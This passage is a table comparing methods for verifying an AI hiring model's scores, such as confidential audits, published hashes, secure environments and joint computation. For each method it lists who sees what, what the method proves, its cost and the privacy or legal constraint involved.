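|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | The auditor sees records and code; the public sees a report | Correct scoring, and real data if the auditor can check the original records | Weeks or months of expert time | A lawful basis for showing the auditor personal data |
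| Published hashes | The public sees codes; an auditor sees a sample of files | The items have not changed since publication | Very low | The deadline for deleting the CVs |
| Model sent to the data | Each employer runs the model; the organiser sees scores | How one model scores at several employers, if they report honestly | Shared labels and staff time at every site | Protecting the vendor's trade secrets |
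| Secure environment | Neither side sees the other's material; the public sees a signed result | A particular model, dataset and scoring code produced the score | About 48 times the normal computing price in the 2025 prototype | CVs still go to a cloud company |
| Joint computation | Each side sees its own data; one or both see group totals | Correct group totals, if both sides enter honest data | At least ten times the usual software testing | Article 4a's ban on passing on sensitive data |
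| Official inspection | The authority sees documents and, if necessary, records | Whatever the authority decides to examine | Staff time for the company and the authority | The authority may request only what it needs |
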